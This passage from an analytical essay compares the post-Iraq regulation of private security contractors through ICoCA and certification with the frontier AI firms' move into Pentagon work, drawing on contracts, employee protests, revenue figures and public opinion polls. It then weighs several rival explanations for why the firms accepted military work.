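The Pentagon sets its condition in a standard contract clause, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023). In combat zones and similar areas, armed contractors must follow PSC.1 or ISO 18788, register their weapons, report every shot they fire and every death they cause, and cooperate with government investigations. But they do not have to show a certificate. When a commenter proposed requiring one, the Pentagon replied in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016) that Congress had only allowed it to consider certificates when comparing bids.

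The State Department has gone further by requiring membership of ICoCA in its contract for guarding diplomats. A federal contract notice republished on SAM Daily (2020) extended this requirement to subcontractors that provide security. ICoCA reports in a case study of the policy that four earlier contractors outside the association did not win renewals, including International Development Solutions, the joint venture with Blackwater's successor.

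ICoCA has an interest in this account, and companies lose contracts for many reasons. It also acknowledges that some companies that won contracts later were not members when they signed them and probably joined afterwards, so the State Department does not seem to have applied its rule strictly at first.

### The Code today

ICoCA is still growing. At its April 2026 board meeting, ICoCA (2026) counted 189 companies, more than half of them certified, and ten member governments, with Belize and Panama the newest. It also had 60 civil society members in late 2025. Its staff told the board that tender requirements, especially in Iraq and Somalia, drive most of the growth, and that the companies' clients generate about 90% of demand for its services. According to ICoCA (2020), clients such as the United Nations, the football federation FIFA and the shipping company Maersk require or prefer ICoCA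 membership when they hire guards.

The association operates on about two million Swiss francs a year. According to its latest annual report, ICoCA (2025), governments provided just over half of its income in 2024 and companies' fees about 39%. It spent more than it received that year, and its reserves fell by more than half.

Few people have used the complaints procedure. ICoCA had received 57 complaints by the middle of 2026, of which 19 alleged a breach of the Code. Fourteen of those 19 arrived in 2026, so outsiders may only now be discovering the procedure, or ICoCA may have changed how it sorts complaints. Many complaints concern unpaid wages and other labour disputes, not violence. ICoCA has ended one company's membership this year and none the year before.

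### Whether certification changed conduct

MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt provide the most detailed evidence. Between February and September 2018, they checked the websites of the 16 companies then certified by ICoCA for land-based work for what the standards require companies to publish, such as a human rights policy and a complaints procedure for outsiders. None met every requirement, and one met none. Two had no complaints procedure for outsiders, and five had procedures aimed mainly at their own employees.

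Some companies had got worse since they were first certified. Policies had disappeared from their websites, and one link to a complaints form was broken for at least eight months.

MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt blame the way certification is funded. Security companies choose and pay their own auditors, and in 2018 only three accredited auditing firms were competing for a small market, so each had a reason not to upset its clients. Governments and companies had also discouraged ICoCA from checking the auditors' work, arguing that this would duplicate it. The result looks much like the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, because companies could hold a certificate without maintaining even the visible parts of what it certified.

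The study measured websites, not behaviour in the field, so its findings may not show how well a company trains its guards. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt had helped to draft the Code and the standards, which gave them unusual knowledge of the system and perhaps some disappointment with how it had turned out.

Jezdimirovic Ranito and Mayer, in *Normalization of mercenary-like private military and security companies*, take a more favourable view, crediting the rules made after the scandals with improving how Western governments hire contractors and how the contractors behave. They worry more about newer Russian-affiliated groups, and about claims that these are morally no different from Western companies. Mayer used to run the Pentagon's policy on armed contractors, so this is partly a former insider's assessment of the official response.

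Even if guards behave better, certification may not be the reason. After Nisour Square, the State Department put its own agents in charge of the guards, and it now requires 164 hours of approved training before they deploy. A government agent in the convoy seems more likely than an audit of the company's paperwork to prevent a reckless shot.

ICoCA has begun to examine conduct directly. In December 2024 it carried out its first field-based review, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, after United Nations experts raised allegations of human rights abuses there. It interviewed guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the certified security company. But its remit did not cover the Tanzanian police, who also work around the mine, so the review could clear the company without establishing whether anyone had abused residents.

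The rules clearly changed which companies could bid for some contracts. The evidence that they changed how guards treat people is much thinner.

### Comparison with frontier AI firms

The State Department depended heavily on Blackwater because it had too few agents to protect its own diplomats. Blackwater's convoys were back on Baghdad's streets within days of the shooting. The Pentagon has depended less on any single AI firm, and was able to replace Claude for most classified work within months. But it may depend as much on the few frontier firms as a group as the State Department did on Blackwater.

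Harm by armed guards is easy to see. The Nisour Square shooting left bodies, witnesses and bullet casings in central Baghdad, and photographs made Abu Ghraib a scandal. A language model's part in a strike is much harder for outsiders to see. The model's prompts and answers could be a better record than a guard's memory, but on a military network they would be secret.

Responsibility was hard to establish even for contractors on the scene. It took seven years to convict the Blackwater guards who fired in Nisour Square, and 16 to get a verdict against CACI. An AI firm could argue more convincingly than CACI that the military was in charge, because CACI's interrogators worked inside the prison, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. There may also be another company between the AI firm and the military, such as Palantir, whose software presents the model's answers to officers.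 Armed contractors now have to report each death they cause, but neither the Pentagon's AI principles nor its directive on autonomous weapons requires a report when a model's advice contributes to a death.

Private security companies' serious rules came after the scandals. ISOA's code existed earlier, but it was the one code to which the companies suggested no changes. AI firms and the Pentagon wrote most of their principles and limits before military AI had a scandal comparable to Nisour Square. Early rules might prevent such a scandal, but the people writing them have to guess what will go wrong, and nobody outside is yet pressing them to be strict.

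The contractors' Code may eventually cover some technology companies. Students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with ICoCA, recommended extending the Code to drones and AI. They also recommended that its definition of a security provider include technology companies that test warfare technology in conflict areas while giving military aid to one side. ICoCA says it will keep considering a revision. Clients drive almost all the demand for membership, so AI firms would have little reason to join unless a large customer required it.

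After Iraq, the US government, the largest military customer, made its security contractors accept more rules as a condition of being hired. So far it has done the opposite with AI firms, and in 2026 the Pentagon made them reduce the limits they set on its use of their products. The conduct of Blackwater's guards had embarrassed the government, whereas its complaint about Anthropic was that the company might stop it from doing something.

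Private security companies and AI firms differ mainly in who else buys from them. Blackwater could not survive without federal contracts, so when the government wanted new rules, the security companies had to accept them or find other work. AI firms earn most of their money from civilian customers and could survive losing the military as a buyer, so a contract clause would be a weaker way to impose standards on them.

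AI firms with civilian customers face a risk that Blackwater did not. The public bought nothing from Blackwater except branded merchandise, so people angry about Nisour Square had almost nothing to boycott. Someone who objects to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon can delete ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not easily escape the anger by changing a name that hundreds of millions of people use.

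## Who accepts the firms' military work, and what caused it

People who gave up ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement are only one of the audiences AI firms have to satisfy. Officials show acceptance by signing contracts, legislators by voting, engineers by staying and customers by paying. Everybody else mostly does nothing unless a pollster asks, and that is the hardest response to interpret, because a person who does nothing may approve of the work, tolerate it or never have heard of it.

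### The Pentagon and Congress

The Pentagon has accepted commercial AI models more fully than any other audience has. It offers them to more than 3 million people through GenAI.mil, and eight companies have agreements for its classified networks. Purchases show only that the buyer wanted the product, so officials' responses to problems are better evidence of acceptance. The Pentagon signed its award to xAI a week after Grok praised Hitler in some answers. When it dropped Claude, it turned to other companies' commercial models. Even then, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos.

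This is pragmatic legitimacy, and perhaps cognitive legitimacy too, since officials no longer seem to find it odd that a chatbot company supplies the armed forces. But officials have accepted this kind of product more than any one supplier. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Palantir's AI platform is now a "program of record", which gives it long-term funding. The frontier firms' 2025 agreements paid only for prototypes.

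Congress has helped the firms mainly by changing how the Pentagon buys. A 2016 provision lets a successful prototype go straight into production, and the Pentagon has since made more than $100 billion of other transaction (OT) agreements. Congress has also made Pentagon buyers responsible for portfolios of related projects, so they can move money between projects more easily.

These laws give the firms regulative legitimacy, but they are weak evidence of what members of Congress think about AI companies. The final vote on a yearly defence act is on the whole package, not on whether a chatbot company should help to choose targets, and many members who voted for the 2016 provision had probably never noticed it. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress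 in March 2026 to investigate Anthropic's designation, but their request doesn't show what Congress thinks.

### Employees

The engineers who protested against Maven in 2018 did not represent the views of their whole profession. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 American AI professionals for a study published in 2020. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and the rest were positive or neutral. The sample was too small to show much about any one company.

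In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Reported signature counts vary widely, mostly because people kept signing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. The Bulletin later reported nearly 1,000 from Google and about a hundred from OpenAI. One of its photo captions gives "thousands", but its text contradicts this, so the best estimate is about 1,100.

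In a second, separate letter in April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Close to 600 people had signed when news of the likely deal leaked. One Google DeepMind researcher later put the number at around a thousand.

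Even so, the protest was much smaller than in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed and the workforce was roughly half its present size. The February demands were also narrower. Signatories asked their leaders to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, so a person could sign and still accept cyber defence, logistics or even software that advises a human on targets. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would hurt American competitiveness, an argument that supporters of military AI could also make.

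The clearest rejection of the work itself came in May 2026, when Google DeepMind employees in London asked the company to recognise two unions. They wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, restore the 2018 pledge on weapons, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% backed the bid in a vote of one union's members. Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff, most of whom had no vote, so the 98% is weak evidence of opinion across the office.

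Few people are known to have resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI told The Decoder that she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026), though early reports called her the head of robotics. At least a dozen people left Google over Maven.

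The small number of resignations doesn't show that the remaining staff approve. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed current and former Google staff who said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. One, who had resigned over Maven, said that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. Silence may therefore indicate tolerance only among staff who knew about the work.

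### Commercial customers

Customers reacted most visibly in the days after OpenAI signed its agreement. Some boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude reached the top of Apple's download chart and, according to the news summary site Briefly, Google's as well. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Complaints probably prompted this, but they came from his own employees as well as customers. Both charts rank free apps, so a first place can reflect a burst of sympathy from people who never become paying customers.

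Revenue is a better measure of whether customers stayed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. It grew fastest in the second quarter, immediately after the Pentagon excluded the company in the first. Growth was about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which implies revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

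The second-quarter figure shows that customers as a whole did not leave Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but not that they came because of the refusal. Revenue had already more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, mostly before the dispute became public. Anthropic also released stronger models in the months that followed, which would have attracted customers anyway. The figure is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have done if contractors had had to stop using Claude, because the California court suspended most of the government's measures on 26 March. Some customers may also have left, since the figure is only a total.

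The figures are even weaker evidence of whether customers accept military work. Claude had been on classified networks since 2024, and Anthropic was willing to go on supplying the Pentagon. A bank that uses Claude to write software may never have thought about this. Such customers give Anthropic pragmatic legitimacy for the product they buy, without considering what the armed forces do with it.

### The public

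Most polls on military AI ask about killer robots or surveillance, which few people would defend in the abstract. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market research firm, asked about AI companies working with the government on technology for national security or defence, which is what the AI firms want people to accept. Other polls, including YouGov (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and a survey for the technology think tank ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), asked who should decide how the armed forces use a model.

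The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) what the government should do when a company refuses. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered weapons, as did a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

| Source | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
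|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Published September 2025, US adults | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| ITIF | 25 February 2026, 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March 2026, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses mass surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate, 12% compel, 16% ban the company, 31% unsure |
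| YouGov | 6–9 March 2026, US adults | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or may the military use the tools as it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
| Change Research | 8–12 March 2026, 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
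| EMI Research Solutions | Published May 2026, sample size not given | Do you support AI companies working with the government on defence? | 31% support, 32% oppose, 37% neither |

Small changes in the options shifted the answers considerably. When Change Research offered voters a compromise between the company and the military in a separate question, 23% chose it, 42% supported the company's right to decide, and 17% supported the military's. The advocacy group's respondents also gave somewhat inconsistent answers. About 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide on their own to kill, but only about 13% opposed requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. Some people probably misread one of the questions or had not thought about the subject before.

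ITIF found that 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, though its survey came two days before the deadline, and attention probably rose afterwards. In EMI's survey, support for the firms' defence work ranged from 22% to 42% across several panels of online volunteers, a much wider spread than the one-point gap between support and opposition in its overall result.

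Party loyalty explains many of the answers about Anthropic. In YouGov's poll, by 64% to 10%, Democrats favoured letting companies restrict military use, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. In Change Research's poll, voters from military families preferred Anthropic's position by 44% to 35%. People who dislike Hegseth may be siding with whichever company he attacks, so their support doesn't mean they approve of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders.

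One Gallup result suggests that the firms' favourite argument could work. Support for American autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when people were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that American defence officials describe the race with China in a similar way. Gallup ran the survey with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which is a reason to look carefully at the wording, but the question seems fair. The result shows that people respond to the argument when a pollster puts it to them, but it doesn't show that the firms' own speeches have reached them.

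The public has not accepted the work as morally legitimate. Most people reject machines that kill without human approval, and more people oppose than support using AI to choose targets. Opposition to AI targeting was strongest among the youngest adults, with 69% against and 24% in favor, and the firms will soon be hiring from this group.

The work doesn't have cognitive legitimacy either. The large neutral group in EMI's poll doesn't show that it does, because many of these respondents had probably never considered the subject, and people readily form opinions when they hear details. In open-ended answers to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), members of both parties praised Anthropic's refusal, while a plurality supported AI in military targeting. The firms have been able to go ahead because the public hasn't paid attention, but a scandal could quickly change that.

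### Comparing the firms

If efforts to build legitimacy won the contracts, the firms that made the most effort should have done best.

| Firm | Visible effort to win acceptance | Award in summer 2025 | Classified-network agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arguments about democracy and deterrence, an executive in the Army reserve | Up to $200 million | Yes |
| Google | New AI principles, gifts to think tanks | Up to $200 million | Yes |
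| xAI | Very little before the award | Up to $200 million | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Published limits and safety tests, models for classified work, a trustee from CNAS | Up to $200 million | No, excluded |
| Meta | Gifts to think tanks, the largest lobbying budget, an executive in the Army reserve, free models for allies | None of the four awards | Not among the eight |

xAI is the hardest case for the theory, because it made so little visible effort and still got the same ceiling as its rivals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also ran SpaceX, which had launched military satellites for years. Officials who trusted SpaceX may have extended that trust to xAI. Legitimacy could still have mattered in that case, but Musk had earned it with rockets and not with public arguments about AI.

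Anthropic did much of what institutional theory recommends. This probably helped it become the first of these firms whose model was widely used on classified networks, although its partnership with Palantir is enough to explain that. Its efforts did not protect it once the Pentagon objected to two of its limits. Hegseth wanted to remove some of what made Anthropic acceptable to its engineers and the public.

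Meta spent more on influence than any of the other firms but has no comparable agreement. It may not have needed one, because contractors can download Llama for free and build on it. Still, its record offers no evidence that gifts or lobbying lead to Pentagon awards.

The 2025 awards are poor evidence for any explanation, because the Pentagon gave four very different companies the same ceiling and initially obligated the same $2 million to at least three of them. If better models or reputations had decided the amounts, the amounts should have differed. The Pentagon seems to have wanted one agreement with each leading developer so that it could compare them. The firms' results differed only in 2026, depending on who accepted the Pentagon's wording.

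### Which came first

The armed forces wanted Silicon Valley's technology long before the frontier firms did anything to win their acceptance. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter told an audience at Stanford that the Pentagon must "renew the bonds of trust" with the industry. At that point the Pentagon was the one seeking acceptance. The procurement specialist Lauren Dailey later said that in Silicon Valley the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer", so it had to change how it did business.

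Technology companies and Washington distrusted each other. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had turned the companies against the intelligence agencies. A few years later Apple refused to unlock a gunman's iPhone for the FBI. According to Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who now works for Anduril, the refusal convinced many in Washington that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious".

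Companies that wanted defence work in those years had to fight for it. Palantir took early money from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm. In 2016 it sued the government to win an Army contract, relying on a 1994 law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own. Palantir, Anduril, Schmidt and the defence associations were mostly responsible for making commercial software normal in defence, and they had done much of this before the frontier firms arrived. Aldrich and Fiol advised new industries to act collectively, which also lets latecomers benefit from other firms' effort.

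The frontier firms usually changed their rules first, then argued publicly for military work, then won contracts. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, published its case for national security work in October and won its contract the following June. Its arguments may have helped it win the contract, but they came too late to have created the demand, and they look more like an explanation of a decision OpenAI had already made. Google's and Meta's gifts to CNAS partly break this pattern because they began before either company changed its rules, but they probably had other purposes.

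### Testing the rival explanations

The Pentagon's demand for high-quality models explains well who received the 2025 awards, since all four winners were leading developers. It also fits Hegseth's praise for Claude even as he threatened to exclude Anthropic, and the fact that parts of the government still wanted the company's models after the ban. It does not explain the exclusion itself, because the Pentagon gave up a model it admired, though it may have judged the alternatives good enough.

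Financial need may help explain why firms accepted military work in 2024 and early 2025, when those with less money were roughly the first to give way. It does not explain the decisions made in 2026, when Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, among the richest companies in the world, accepted the Pentagon's wording even though the sums were trivial to them, and Anthropic did not. Investors' hopes are a slightly better explanation. Venture capital funding for defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the Bulletin, but most of that came after three of the four firms had changed their rules.

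Easier contracts are another possible cause. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* found that AI companies saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules. If easier contracts were the cause, agreements should have followed soon after the rules changed, and all four firms did receive OTs within months of Hegseth's memo. But this explains the speed of the agreements better than the firms' willingness to make them. The explanation also overlaps with legitimacy-building, because trade associations had campaigned for OTs for years.

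Compulsion fits the events of 2026 better than any other explanation, since the companies agreed to the Pentagon's wording soon after seeing Anthropic punished. But firms acting under pressure would likely have kept objecting, whereas Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

The contract terms also differed. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic mass surveillance. Under Google's contract, its models "should not be used for" such purposes, but that wording doesn't bind the Pentagon, and Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that get in the government's way. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and the rest may weaken the guarantee. If the difference is real, the companies had some room to bargain, and Google either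 bargained badly or cared less about such protection.

If compulsion explains why the firms dropped their old limits, those limits should return when the pressure lifts. Nobody has been able to test this yet, because the California ruling removed only part of the threat and the D.C. Circuit has let the other designation stand. If the full court overturned that designation and Google and OpenAI did not try to restore stricter terms, pressure would look more like an excuse than the cause.

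Legitimacy could still explain why other audiences did not stop the sales. Google lost the Maven contract in 2018 because it lost its engineers' consent, so their acceptance was necessary then. By 2026 a similar protest there had failed, but the engineers attribute this to layoffs, closed mailing lists and secrecy, and hardly any say that Google persuaded them.
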